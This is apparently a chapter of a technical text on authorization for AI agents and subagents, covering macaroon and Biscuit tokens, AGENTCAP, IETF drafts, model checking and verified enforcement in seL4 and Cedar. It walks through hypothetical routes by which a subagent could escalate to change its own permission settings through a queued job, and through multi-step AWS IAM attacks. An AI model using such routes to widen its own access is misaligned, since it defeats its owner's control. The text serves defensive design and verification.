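A macaroon is a token that contains every limit in the chain. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) bases the design on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, and the value doesn't reveal the key.

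Suppose the archive has a secret root key, K, and gives the employer a macaroon for all the company's files. The employer, Ana and the assistant each add one restriction before passing it on:

```
archive:    t0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 71")
employer:   t1 = HMAC(t0, "folder = ana/project")
Ana:        t2 = HMAC(t1, "operation = read")
assistant:  t3 = HMAC(t2, "file = budget.txt")
```

Each value is the key for the next one. The subagent receives the four pieces of text and t3, but none of the earlier values. When the subagent requests the file, the archive looks up K under "grant 71", recomputes the chain and compares the result with t3. It then checks that the request meets all three restrictions. The archive needs no record of Ana, the assistant or the subagent.

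The subagent can add a restriction by computing HMAC(t3, "time < 17:00"). It would need t2 to remove the restriction to `budget.txt` and t1 to remove "operation = read", neither of which it can compute from t3. Adding "operation = write" wouldn't let it write, because every restriction must hold and no request can be both a read and a write. The protection depends on the assistant keeping its own token private, since a subagent that can read the assistant's memory can take t2.

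A macaroon has the opposite weakness to token exchange, because it contains all the limits but not who added them. The archive can verify that someone with the employer's token restricted it to Ana's folder, but not that Ana agreed to anything. The employer can fix this by adding a restriction that requires a fresh confirmation from its login server. The restriction contains an encrypted key that lets the archive verify the confirmation without contacting that server.

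### Chains that any service can check

Anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one, because both require K. The archive therefore can't let a partner company check its macaroons without also giving it the power to create them.

With public-key signatures, creating a signature requires a private key, while verifying it requires only the public key. Birgisson and colleagues describe a version in which the sender creates a new pair of keys for each delegation. The sender signs a statement containing the new public key and the restrictions, and gives the recipient the new private key. The recipient can extend the chain in the same way. A service that knows the first public key can check the first statement, use the key inside it to check the second, and so on through the chain.

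Biscuit is a public-key token with the same purpose. According to its specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, any system that knows the root public key can verify a token. Holders can narrow a token without contacting anyone by adding restrictions written in a small logic language. If Ana's employer issued Biscuits, the archive and its partners could all check the subagent's token without being able to make one.

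Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply signed chains to agents. A policy engine outside the language model issues a token for one action on one resource, tied to one agent and one session. It also sets an expiry time and a budget of calls. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call. An agent can delegate its token only if the policy has a rule for that type of sender and recipient, and every child token must meet five conditions:

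```
action(child)   = action(parent)
resource(child) = resource(parent)
budget(child)   ≤ budget(parent)
expiry(child)   ≤ expiry(parent)
depth(child)    < depth(parent)
```

Depth is the number of further delegations allowed. A chain for reading Ana's project folder might look like this:

| Holder | Calls | Expires after | Delegations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 5 | 60 seconds | 2 |
| Subagent | 3 | 30 seconds | 1 |
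| Subagent's helper | 3 | 30 seconds | 0 |

A gateway in front of the tools checks the chain from the helper back to the policy engine. At each hop, it verifies the signature, compares the limits with those recorded for the parent, and looks for a revocation. It repeats these checks for every request.

Under these conditions, a child token must have the same action and resource as its parent, so the assistant can't narrow a folder token to `budget.txt` when it delegates, as it could with a macaroon. It would need a separate token for that file. The conditions also compare each child's budget only with its parent's, so an assistant with five calls could give five to each of ten subagents, for fifty in total, unless the gateway also counts all the calls against one limit.

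Birgisson and colleagues preferred HMAC partly because it was faster. On their server, creating an RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds, while computing an HMAC took about 3 microseconds. AGENTCAP uses a newer signature method and handles a three-level chain in about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is now a weak reason to avoid signatures.

But AGENTCAP doesn't yet solve the archive's problem. An outside service could check the signatures, but it would also need up-to-date records of revocations and remaining calls, which the gateway keeps. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run agents and servers to future work.

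### Revoking a whole branch

If Ana revokes the assistant's token, everything derived from it should stop working too, but token exchange doesn't guarantee this. The old and new tokens have no lasting link, and Jones and colleagues let each implementation decide whether revoking the old one also revokes the new one. A server may even issue a refresh token, which can be used to get new access after the original credential expires. An hourly job with such a token could keep its access after Ana revokes the assistant's.

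In AGENTCAP, revoking one token disables every chain that passes through it, because the gateway checks each hop. The archive could do something similar with macaroons by keeping a list of cancelled values. The archive recomputes t2 whenever it checks a token derived from the one Ana gave the assistant, so a single entry for t2 would cancel the whole branch. Deleting K would be simpler but would also cut off everyone else at the company.

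Another method uses the fact that nobody can remove a restriction from a token. Ana adds a restriction that requires a confirmation from a revocation service, which issues confirmations that last one minute. Every token the assistant passes on inherits this requirement. When Ana tells the service to stop issuing them, all the tokens in that branch stop working within a minute, even though she has no list of the subagents.

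All of these methods need a record outside the token. The package page *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* likewise leaves revocation to external systems, although a Biscuit can carry an expiry date. A service that verifies tokens entirely offline can't tell whether Ana has revoked one, so she may have to wait until it expires.

### Stolen tokens

Macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens, so anyone with a copy can use them. The software around the language model should store them and attach them to requests, as it should with other plain-text capabilities, so that the model never sees them.

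Restrictions such as a limit to one network address or a lifetime of a few seconds can make a stolen token less useful, because the thief can't remove them. If the authorization server doesn't check which program is requesting a token exchange, theft is more dangerous because the thief can trade the stolen token for others.

Binding the token to its holder gives stronger protection. Birgisson and colleagues describe a restriction that requires each request to include a message signed with a particular private key, so a thief who copies the token but not the key cannot use it. Subagents inherit this restriction, so if Ana binds the macaroon to the assistant's key, a subagent can use it only when the assistant signs the request. A public-key chain can avoid this by naming a new key at each hop, provided that each recipient creates its own key pair and keeps the private key to itself. AGENTCAP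 names the recipient of each delegation, and its gateway checks which agent is presenting the token.

Binding a token to its holder stops a thief from using it, but it doesn't stop a deceived assistant from presenting its own token and passing every check. Binding also partly answers an objection to depth limits. Bucci and colleagues argue that limits on further delegation make systems less secure, because a program that can't delegate will share its credentials or make requests for others. Either way, the log no longer shows who was responsible. AGENTCAP's binding blocks the first workaround as long as agents can't also share the credentials that identify them. It can't block the second, because a helper with no delegations left can still read the file and send its contents to any program it can reach. A depth limit therefore keeps chains short enough to audit but doesn't limit who benefits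 from the access they grant.

### Root grants that are too broad

Like DelegateGuard's monitor, a service that checks a token chain will enforce the first grant even if it is too broad. Suresh and Gao acknowledge that AGENTCAP can't make up for a policy that permits too much.

A grant can also become broader without any change to the token. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a "delete" operation. Old tokens that don't specify operations might then permit deletion. They suggest refusing the new operation to old tokens, or writing into each token which version of the service it covers.

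A settings service that uses macaroons could keep the permission settings out of every agent's root grant by having its own root key and never issuing an agent a token based on it. Adding restrictions to the assistant's other tokens could then never produce a settings token. With token exchange, the authorization server would have to refuse every agent's request for a settings token, including requests that come through the scheduler.

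### Standards in late 2026

Several Internet-Drafts propose ways to close the gaps in token exchange. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors. It defines six formats, three "declared" and three "verified", which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. The June draft expires on 17 December 2026.

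*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record who authorized an action and who carried it out. Its April version expired on 1 November. *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026) would trace each agent's authority to a responsible human but doesn't define a protocol or token format.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page says the initiative aims to foster industry-led standards. The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST wants agents to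 have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. In September, NIST finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. Suresh and Gao describe the authorization rules in its November 2025 revision, which use OAuth to control access to a server and tie each token to a specific resource. A token for Ana's mail server therefore shouldn't work at the archive. But the rules don't standardize limits on individual calls, such as where an argument may come from or which permissions an agent may not combine. Even if the archive followed both this revision and the token exchange standard, it would have no standard way to check the limits that Ana's assistant set for its subagent.

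## Model checking of permission systems

Model checking can determine, before an agent runs, whether a series of permitted requests would let the agent change its own permissions. It does this by trying every possible order of steps in a finite formal model. A service that verifies tokens can't detect such a series because it checks one request at a time.

A state is everything the formal model records at one moment, such as who holds which permissions and which jobs are waiting. Transitions are the rules for moving from one state to the next. Each has a condition and an effect, like the commands of Harrison and colleagues. The owner also chooses an invariant, a statement that should hold in every state the system can reach. Ana's invariant would be that the assistant can't change the permission settings.

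A program called a model checker does the search:

1. It puts the starting state on a list.
2. It takes the next state from the list and tests the invariant. If the invariant fails, the checker stops and prints the steps that led there. This is the counterexample trace.
3. Otherwise, it applies every transition whose condition is true and adds each new state to the end of the list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. The invariant then holds in every reachable state.

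This order always produces a shortest trace, and nobody has to devise an induction like the one for the file system. But the number of states can be enormous, because each added yes/no fact doubles it. Ana's full access matrix has 192 yes/no entries, so it has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible states. People who use model checking therefore leave out most of a system's details, and their results depend on which details they keep.

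### Five facts about Ana's job queue

Take the original version of Ana's assistant, which may add jobs to a queue, and her scheduler, which runs every job under her account. Suppose the assistant starts a subagent and gives it the right to add jobs too. This obeys the attenuation rule, because the assistant has that right itself. Five yes/no facts are enough to describe what can happen next:

| Fact | Meaning |
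|---|---|
| S | A subagent is running |
| Q | The subagent may add jobs to the queue |
| W | A job is waiting in the queue |
| R | A job is running with Ana's rights |
| C | The assistant may change the permission settings |

All five are false at the start, and the invariant is that C stays false. There are six transitions:

```
START:  if not S             then S becomes true
SHARE:  if S and not Q       then Q becomes true
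QUEUE:  if S and Q and not W then W becomes true
RUN:    if W                 then W becomes false and R becomes true
EDIT:   if R                 then R becomes false and C becomes true
STOP:   if S                 then S and Q become false
```

EDIT stands for a job that adds a line to the settings file and then ends. Its only condition is that a job has Ana's rights.

Five facts have 32 combinations, and this system can reach 24 of them. In the other eight, the subagent isn't running but may still add jobs, which STOP prevents. C is true in 12 of the 24, so the invariant fails. The shortest trace has five steps:

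| Step | Transition | S | Q | W | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | no | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | START | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | SHARE | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | QUEUE | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | RUN | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | EDIT | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Ana can't prevent this by stopping the subagent after step 3. STOP leaves the job in the queue, so RUN and EDIT can still follow.

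To repair the system, she can have the scheduler run each job with the rights of whoever queued it. Only one transition changes:

```
RUN:    if W                 then W becomes false
```

R now never becomes true. A second search reaches only six states. The system has no subagent, a subagent without the right to add jobs, or a subagent with that right, and in each case a job may or may not be waiting. C is false in all six states and no transition leads out of them, so the invariant holds however long the system runs.

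Ana could instead remove SHARE, so that subagents never get the right to add jobs. The checker would then find only two states and report that the invariant holds. But she would still be in danger, because the assistant can add a job itself and none of the six transitions represents that. If she adds that transition, the checker finds a three-step attack on the system without SHARE. The system with the repaired scheduler still passes, with the same six states.

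Even that pass doesn't cover the home folder, which isn't among the five facts. A search, like a proof, covers only the side effects that someone has included in the model.

### OpenClaw's passing and failing checks

Developers of real agents can also check a repaired system alongside a broken one. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes a set of formal models in TLA+, a language for specifying states and transitions. A checker called TLC searches them. They cover eight groups of claims:

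| Subject | Claim |
|---|---|
| Network access | Opening the gateway to other machines without a login can allow remote compromise. A token or password blocks attackers who lack it. |
| Running commands | A command on a connected machine must satisfy a list of allowed commands and, if the owner has configured this, get live approval. Nobody can reuse an approval. |
| New senders | Requests to pair with the agent expire, and only a limited number can be pending. |
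| Group chats | If the agent responds only to mentions, an unauthorized control command can't get around that rule. |
| Separate sessions | Direct messages from different people don't share a session unless someone has linked or configured them that way. |
| Overlapping requests | The limit on pending requests still holds when several arrive at once, and no duplicates appear. |
| Repeated deliveries | All parts of an event keep the same identity, and the agent doesn't process a retry twice. |
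| Session settings | Settings that separate conversations follow a fixed order of precedence, and links merge only the people they name. |

The page lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 that should fail. Those that should fail use formal models that contain a realistic bug. For example, the software may count the pending requests and then add a new one in a separate step. If the limit is three and two requests are pending, two more that arrive together can both pass the count, leaving four pending. In the passing version, the software locks the list so that counting and adding happen as one step.

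A passing check is more informative if the same check fails when the formal model is deliberately broken. A check might pass only because the model cannot represent two overlapping requests. If the same claim fails once the lock is removed, the model can represent at least that error. Likewise, the failure of Ana's original RUN rule makes it more informative that her repaired rule passes.

The project acknowledges that the formal models aren't the full TypeScript program and may diverge from it. A pass covers only the states that TLC explores, and some claims depend on the owner having deployed and configured OpenClaw correctly. No automatic process reruns the checks when the code changes.

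Outsiders also can't rerun the checks, because the formal models were in a separate repository that is no longer publicly reachable. OpenClaw has therefore withdrawn the instructions and tells readers to ask the maintainers for a current location. The page names the checks but gives no state counts or saved traces. For now, the page is evidence of which errors the developers considered, but other people have to take the results on trust.

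None of the claims is that an agent can't change its own permissions. The claim about running commands comes closest, but it would still be true if an owner put a general file-editing command on the allowed list and the agent used it to edit its configuration.

### Multi-step attacks on cloud permissions

The permission system in Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, is so complicated that people often can't tell what their own rules allow. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) builds a formal model of the system to search for attacks that take several steps.

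Their introductory example involves a role, which is a set of permissions that a principal can temporarily take on. An administrator role in department 2 may create and edit any role in that department except itself. A separate rule lets only roles from department 1 read a store of classified files. An attacker who controls the administrator role can still read them:

1. Create a new role in department 2.
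2. Give the new role permission to change the rules on file stores.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the rule that protects the classified files.
5. Read the files.

The same could happen with an agent that can't edit its own permissions but can set those of its subagents.

Scheduled jobs also have a close counterpart in Amazon's cloud functions, which are small programs that run with a role of their own. An attacker who can replace a function's code and start it can make the new code print the role's credentials, and so gain all of the role's permissions.

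Shevrin and Margalit simplified their formal model to keep it manageable. A policy document can only be original, updated or deleted. They assume that an attacker who can update a policy will make it as permissive as possible, so the checker doesn't have to try every possible text. The model has a fixed number of empty slots for new roles. They also leave out firewalls and assume the attacker already knows what is in the account.

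They also didn't assume that gaining permissions always helps an attacker or that losing them never does. In Amazon's system, a new policy can allow one action while forbidding another, so an attacker may have to give up some access to get more later.

Shevrin and Margalit search for attacks using bounded model checking. For each number of steps, the software generates a logical formula that can be made true if an attack of that length exists. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true, and those values describe the attack. The full method can also use induction to prove that no attack of any length exists, but they left that part out because they wanted to find attacks.

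Shevrin and Margalit tested their checker on pre-production data from a large financial institution with about 100 accounts. The institution's security team made 141 requests, in each case to find out who could reach a certain target. The checker found at least one route for 99 of them. About 60 percent of the routes had a single step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Only two routes had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing.

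One finding came from a policy that somebody had apparently copied from another account without changing the account numbers. The policy was meant to stop a role from performing certain actions, but it named the role in the old account, so the role with the same name in the new account could perform those actions.

The other 42 requests produced no route of up to ten steps. Shevrin and Margalit judged that the targets were unreachable, but they warn that this isn't a proof, because the search would miss any attack that took more than ten steps or used an action missing from the formal model. Their positive results are much stronger evidence, because they replayed every detected attack in a test environment to confirm that it worked.

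Running time depended heavily on the size of the search. On a laptop, every test in a single account took less than 40 seconds, with up to about 700 resources and five steps. Finding a two-step attack took 63 seconds across ten accounts and 389 seconds across eighty. The abstract's claim of under a minute for "tens of AWS accounts" is therefore too optimistic, but a check that takes a few minutes is still practical before changing an organization's permissions.

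### Limits on steps and limits on size

The cloud study limited both the length of an attack and the number of new roles. The two limits have different consequences.

Limiting the number of steps in a search won't cause a checker to miss an attack if the limit is high enough. A shortest attack never visits the same state twice, so in a formal model with 32 states it can't have more than 31 steps. A checker often finishes sooner. In Ana's repaired system, the search reaches all six states within five steps.

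Induction can also remove the limit on steps, but it may need a stronger invariant. For Ana's repaired system, "C is false" isn't enough, because R is true in some states where C is false, and EDIT would then make C true. "R and C are both false" works, because no transition from such a state can make either of them true.

A limit on size is harder to remove. A theorem shows that no algorithm can decide safety for every system, but model checking can decide it for systems with finitely many states, such as all those in Murray's thesis, *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (2010).

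No general method can calculate how many principals a checker must include to find every possible failure. If one existed, a checker could decide whether any system is safe by searching it at that size, which the theorem rules out. But for a particular system, someone may be able to prove that any failure possible with a thousand principals is also possible with two or three.

### Small systems that stand for large ones

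Murray gives such a proof for a program called a guard, which checks whether an object is genuine. Every genuine object has a reference to a storage slot that it shares with the guard. The guard clears the slot and asks the object to put a reference to itself there. If the reference in the slot matches the object, the guard accepts the object as genuine.

Murray described the guard and a few other objects in CSP, a mathematical language for programs that exchange messages. A checker called FDR then compared every sequence of messages the system could produce with the sequences a safe guard would allow. Untrusted objects could send any message to any object they had a reference to, so the result didn't depend on their code.

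The first version failed because the guard accepted itself as a genuine object, which it wasn't. A genuine object called the guard to check the guard itself. Just after the guard cleared the slot, the object put a reference to the guard there, so the guard found a match. Murray changed the rules so that a genuine object could store only a reference to itself, ran the check again and found no errors.

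That second check covered only four objects. Murray extended it to any finite number in two stages.

The first stage replaces all the untrusted objects with one that has all their identities and references. This object can do anything the group could do, and possibly more. If the check passes for the combined object, it would therefore also pass for the group, but a failure might be a false alarm.

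The second stage reduces the number of identities. The programs treat all untrusted identities alike, so any sequence of messages remains possible after some of those identities are merged. Suppose the guard in a system with a thousand identities sends its answer to the wrong caller. If the thousand are merged into two, with the right caller in one group and the wrong caller in the other, the same error appears in the smaller system. Murray shows that the other possible errors also remain after such a merger, so checking systems with one and two identities is enough.

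A standard theorem would have required up to eight identities. Murray reduced this to two by letting the guard in the formal model reject any object at any time. This only adds possible behaviours, so if the model passes the check, the real guard would too. For systems with several genuine objects, the change cut the checking time from about 24 hours to a few seconds.

Ana could use a similar argument for her subagents if the monitor treated them all alike. The argument wouldn't work with a rule that counted them, such as a limit of ten, because merging applies only to programs that don't use the number of identities. Checking a system with two subagents wouldn't test what happens when an eleventh starts.

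Assumptions about timing matter as well as the size of the system. In an earlier paper, *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, Murray checked the same designs under two such assumptions. The first was that only one object can act at a time, as in some programming languages, and the second was that objects can act simultaneously, as separate programs do in an operating system.

A design for revoking access passed under the first assumption and failed under the second. It works much like the forwarder and off switch that Ana put in front of the quiet-hours wrapper. In her terms, the counterexample goes like this:

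1. The assistant sends a message to the forwarder.
2. The forwarder checks the switch, which is on.
3. Ana turns the switch off and gets confirmation.
4. The forwarder, having finished its check, delivers the message.

The quiet hours could therefore change just after Ana has revoked the assistant's access. That would do little harm, but a late message that changed permission settings could restore the access she had just removed. Murray's thesis found that the design still satisfies a slightly weaker form of revocation when objects act at the same time. The full guarantee requires the forwarder to check the switch and deliver the message in one indivisible step.

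Another design locks a reference in a box that only the holder of a matching opener can open. FDR first reported an attack even when only one object acted at a time, but the attack required a program to return from calls in an order that the languages in question forbid. Once Murray excluded that order, the design passed. When objects could act simultaneously, however, there was a real attack in which an object with the opener but no box could get the contents if another object used the box at the wrong moment. Ana's assistant, subagents and scheduler are separate programs, so a check that lets only one of them act at a time could miss attacks like these.

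### Checks on delegation between agents

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, applied model checking to chains of delegation between agents in government work. A central service issues every delegation token and checks every tool call. Patil used TLC to check six properties:

- An agent can delegate only permissions that it has.
- Every policy that applied to the original request still applies further down the chain.
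- An auditor can trace any action back to the person who authorized the chain.
- After the service detects a violation, only a limited number of unauthorized actions can follow.
- Agents can make only the calls that their tokens list.
- They can return only the permitted types of output.

A seventh property, whether a subtask matches the user's intent, depends on a language classifier that can make mistakes, so Patil left it out of the check. TLC found no violations in two versions of the formal model, one with 368,509 states and the other with 2,744,789.

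These numbers are hard to interpret because Patil doesn't give the number of agents or permissions behind them, so a reader can't tell whether the larger search covered long chains or only many combinations in short ones. The property about unauthorized actions is also weaker than it sounds. It allows none with high-risk tools, which need approval for every call, but any number with low-risk tools, whose calls an auditor reviews only afterwards. If a system classed "add a job to the queue" as low-risk, this property wouldn't restrict how many jobs a compromised agent could add.

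The first property is the most relevant to an owner, but it nearly repeats the rule that enforces it. The service signs a token only if the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's, and the invariant is that they always are. Patil accepts that the properties hold "by construction" and depend on the service's code being correct. The search can still catch a mistake in how the rules interact, such as revocation or expiry opening another way to get a token.

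Buckley and Schroeder de Witt address some of these difficulties with the evaluators they built for Conflux, which permits an action only if everyone who influenced it is allowed to take it. Their first evaluator, SLED, searches a finite formal model of a defence without running a language model. At each step, SLED lets the agent propose any action that the interface accepts, so a pass applies even when an attacker fully controls the agent.

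SLED searched every state of five small systems, each with two or three principals and either 30 or 58 states, and found no violation. The original software let the agent propose at most three actions in its last step. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt raised this limit to six, and all five systems still passed, so the lower limit had not caused the search to miss an error in these systems.

Larger systems quickly became too much for it. They generated 12 environments and tried to list every sequence of steps to a depth of three, with an hour for each. Only three finished:

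| Principals | Data items | Actions | Sequences at depth 3 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 5,844,441 | yes |
| 24 | 5 | 4 | 5,844,441 | yes |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 53,089,273 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | at least 239,979,008 | no |

The last row shows one of the nine searches that ran out of time. Its system has the fewest principals but the most data items, so the number of principals is a poor guide to how long a search will take. None of the three searches that had finished could finish at a depth of four. The subagent needs five steps to take over Ana's settings, and this search would not reach that depth in a system of realistic size unless someone simplified the system first.

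Another test covered code that starts later, such as a subagent or a scheduled job. Of 20 sample tasks, 12 depended on what such code would do. When SLED didn't examine that code, it had to treat all 12 as possible violations. When it did, seven were safe, and five had an unsafe branch that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt had planted. A check on Ana's assistant that left out the contents of queued jobs would also have to assume the worst or risk missing an attack.

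They also prove that testing a defence from outside can't establish that it will always work. A monitor could follow its rules for the first thousand requests and permit everything after that. In any test of up to a thousand requests, it would behave exactly like a monitor without the fault. A formal model avoids this problem because it includes a description of what the monitor will do in future, but the result is only as reliable as that description.

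Their second evaluator, SLED-V, tests whether an invariant holds because of the rules. It weakens the condition of one rule at a time and checks the invariant again. If the invariant then fails in some reachable state, SLED-V classes it as "checked". If no weakening makes it fail, the formal model may be unable to express a violation, and the pass is little evidence that the defence works.

Even a "checked" result can mislead. If someone removed the condition from EDIT in Ana's repaired system, a job could change the settings without her rights. The invariant would fail at once, so it would count as "checked". But after the repair EDIT can never run, and weakening it doesn't test the scheduler. Putting the old RUN rule back is a better test, because it undoes the change that was supposed to protect her. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge this weakness.

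Their own checks with SLED-V are still very small. The reference version has one principal, one action and one permission, so a pass confirms only that the rule correctly blocks or allows that action. They also ran 11 variants through two solvers and a reference interpreter, which agreed on all of them. This agreement is evidence that the three tools interpret the rules the same way, but showing that the program enforcing Conflux's rules on a real agent follows them would require a separate argument about its code.

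## Machine-checked proofs of enforcement code

People can write such an argument in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference is valid. The proof can cover any number of principals and steps, so it doesn't need the size limits of a search.

A proof assistant can't check whether its definitions describe the software that Ana runs. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), the proof assistant Lean checks that the theorems follow from the definitions. Applying the theorems to a deployed system requires further assumptions, which the paper states. Developers can narrow the gap between the definitions and the software by proving that the code matches the definitions, testing the code against them, or running the definitions themselves as the program.

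### seL4 and the take-grant rules

seL4 is the core of an operating system. It controls memory and passes messages between programs, and leaves files and mail to ordinary software. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010), in *seL4*, put its size at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. A program running on seL4 has no power beyond its capabilities, and every request to the kernel must use one.

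*Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, by Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, describes these capabilities with a variant of the take-grant rules that has no "take" right. Two programs are connected if a chain of "grant" arrows joins them. The direction of the arrows still doesn't matter, because a program with "grant" over itself and a neighbour can give the neighbour "grant" over that first program.

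A proof of about 2,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL shows that no sequence of operations can connect two existing programs that weren't connected at the start. If the assistant starts out unconnected to any program with a capability for the settings, no program can ever pass it one. Checking connections this way can give false alarms for small, fixed systems in which programs can't create anything or grant themselves capabilities.

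This proof was about a description of seL4, and Elkaduwe and colleagues only sketched how to connect it to the code. Two later attempts to prove that the kernel follows the take-grant rules got stuck because one kernel call corresponds to several take-grant steps, and a capability that a later step needs may have moved or disappeared before that step.

### A bound on what a component can change

In 2011, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, solved this problem by comparing the system with a fixed policy instead. The policy is a graph. Each node is a label for a component, which may consist of thousands of kernel objects, and each arrow lists the rights that one component has over another. If Ana's assistant ran on seL4, part of her policy might look like this:

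```
assistant --Send, Reset-->     requests
monitor   --Receive, Reset-->  requests
monitor   --Read, Write-->     settings
```

Here "requests" is an endpoint, a kernel object through which programs exchange messages. Every capability for an endpoint includes Reset, which allows a waiting message to be cancelled. The policy can also include Grant, which lets a sender attach capabilities to a message, and Everything, which stands for any other power and counts as full control.

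The integrity theorem limits what can change when a component calls the kernel. Suppose the assistant makes a call. For each kernel object, one of these must be true afterwards:

- The object belongs to the assistant.
- The object hasn't changed.
- The object is a program that was waiting for a message, the assistant has Send on that endpoint, and the only changes are those of delivering the message.
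- The change is one of a few others that the policy permits, such as cancelling a waiting message.

Similar rules apply to ordinary memory. The assistant has no right to write to the settings, so its call can't change them. This also holds for a series of calls.

A second theorem, authority confinement, shows that the graph stays accurate. A system fits its policy if every power in it appears as an arrow in the graph, including capabilities, the page tables through which a program writes directly to memory, and messages still waiting for delivery. If the system fits the policy before a kernel call, it also fits afterwards. By induction, the assistant never gains a right that the graph lacks.

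These theorems apply to the C code because Klein and colleagues had already proved that the code behaves as its formal specification describes. Sewell and colleagues wrote another 10,500 lines of definitions and proofs over four months, using about 10 person-months of work. They found no violation of integrity in the kernel. An earlier proof had exposed a few access-control errors in the kernel's specification, involving capabilities that made little sense, such as read-only access to a running program.

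The monitor still needs its own proof. The policy lets it change the settings, so the integrity theorem doesn't rule out the monitor changing them in response to a misleading message from the assistant. Integrity also doesn't limit what the assistant can read. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code also enforces limits on information flow.

### Passing capabilities to a subagent

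Authority confinement can't hold for every policy. If the assistant could send a capability to a program that the policy says should never have it, one message would make the graph wrong. Sewell and colleagues therefore set four conditions for the component whose calls they want to bound:

- It doesn't have Everything over any other component.
- It has every right over itself.
- If one component has Grant on an endpoint and another can receive messages there, each has Everything over the other.
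- It can deliver any interrupt message, because a device may interrupt while any component is running.

The condition on Grant is strict for two reasons. First, a sender can put any capability into the receiver's table, which also lets it take capabilities away later. Second, the theorem attributes each change to whichever component is running, so when the receiver's call completes the transfer, the receiver appears to have given itself new rights.

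If the assistant starts a subagent and sends it a capability for the project folder, the conditions require the two to share a label, along with any further subagents that get capabilities this way. The theorem limits what the group can do but not what one member can do to another. This is enough to protect the settings if no member of the group has a right over them, but it doesn't show that the subagent can't read Ana's mail.

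Ana could set a tighter limit with a small launcher program that starts each subagent, puts capabilities directly into the subagent's table, and connects it to the assistant through an endpoint without Grant. The launcher would itself break the conditions because it would have Everything over the subagents, so someone would have to verify its code separately.

Sewell and colleagues describe a device with this structure that connects one terminal to either of two networks without letting information flow between them. Whenever the user switches networks, a small trusted manager deletes the old router and starts a new one with access to only one network. The router is a copy of Linux, which is far too large to verify, but the theorem limits what the router can change, and no one has to examine its code for that limit to hold. An agent's language model could be confined in the same way. The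 manager's actions need a separate proof, and a new policy applies after each switch.

### Cedar's specification and its production code

seL4 can confine a program to sending requests, but other software has to decide which requests to allow. Amazon's open-source language Cedar is for writing rules of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway. Ana's policies might include these:

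```
permit (principal in Group::"agents",
        action == Action::"write",
        resource in Folder::"home");

forbid (principal in Group::"agents",
        action == Action::"change",
        resource == File::"settings");
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote this rule and most of the rest of the language as a program in Lean. They proved the following:

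- If a "forbid" policy applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If no "permit" policy applies, Cedar denies the request.
- The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision, and neither do duplicates.
- Cedar can skip policies that its index rules out for a request without changing the decision.
- If Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error.
- Every function finishes.

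The definitions take 1,673 lines and the proofs 5,714. Most of the proof lines concern the validator. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the validator proofs took 18 person-days.

The validator matters to an owner because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. If Ana misspells an attribute in a "forbid" policy, Cedar may skip the policy and allow what she meant to prohibit. The validator catches such mistakes, but its theorem covers only type errors, so a validated policy can still fail if its arithmetic produces too large a number. Ana is safer if she never permits the dangerous action, because Cedar then denies it even if every "forbid" policy fails.

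Amazon runs a Rust program in production instead of the Lean one, partly because Lean has fewer libraries and fewer experienced developers. To compare the two, Disselkoen and colleagues generate millions of random policies and requests, run them through both programs and look for different answers. They run each test for six hours a day. AWS releases a new version only if the definitions, proofs and tests are up to date.

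These comparisons and other random tests of the Rust code found 21 bugs. Some were in the Lean definitions, which rejected a valid internet address, for example. Work on the proofs exposed four more bugs, all in the validator, including one that made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed that bug because those inputs were so unlikely to come up.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. In one, the Rust code implemented the "in" operation incorrectly. Ana's policies use "in" to decide whether a subagent belongs to the group of agents, so such a bug could let a subagent do what her "forbid" policy prohibits, even though every theorem about the Lean program remained true. The developers have fixed all nine.

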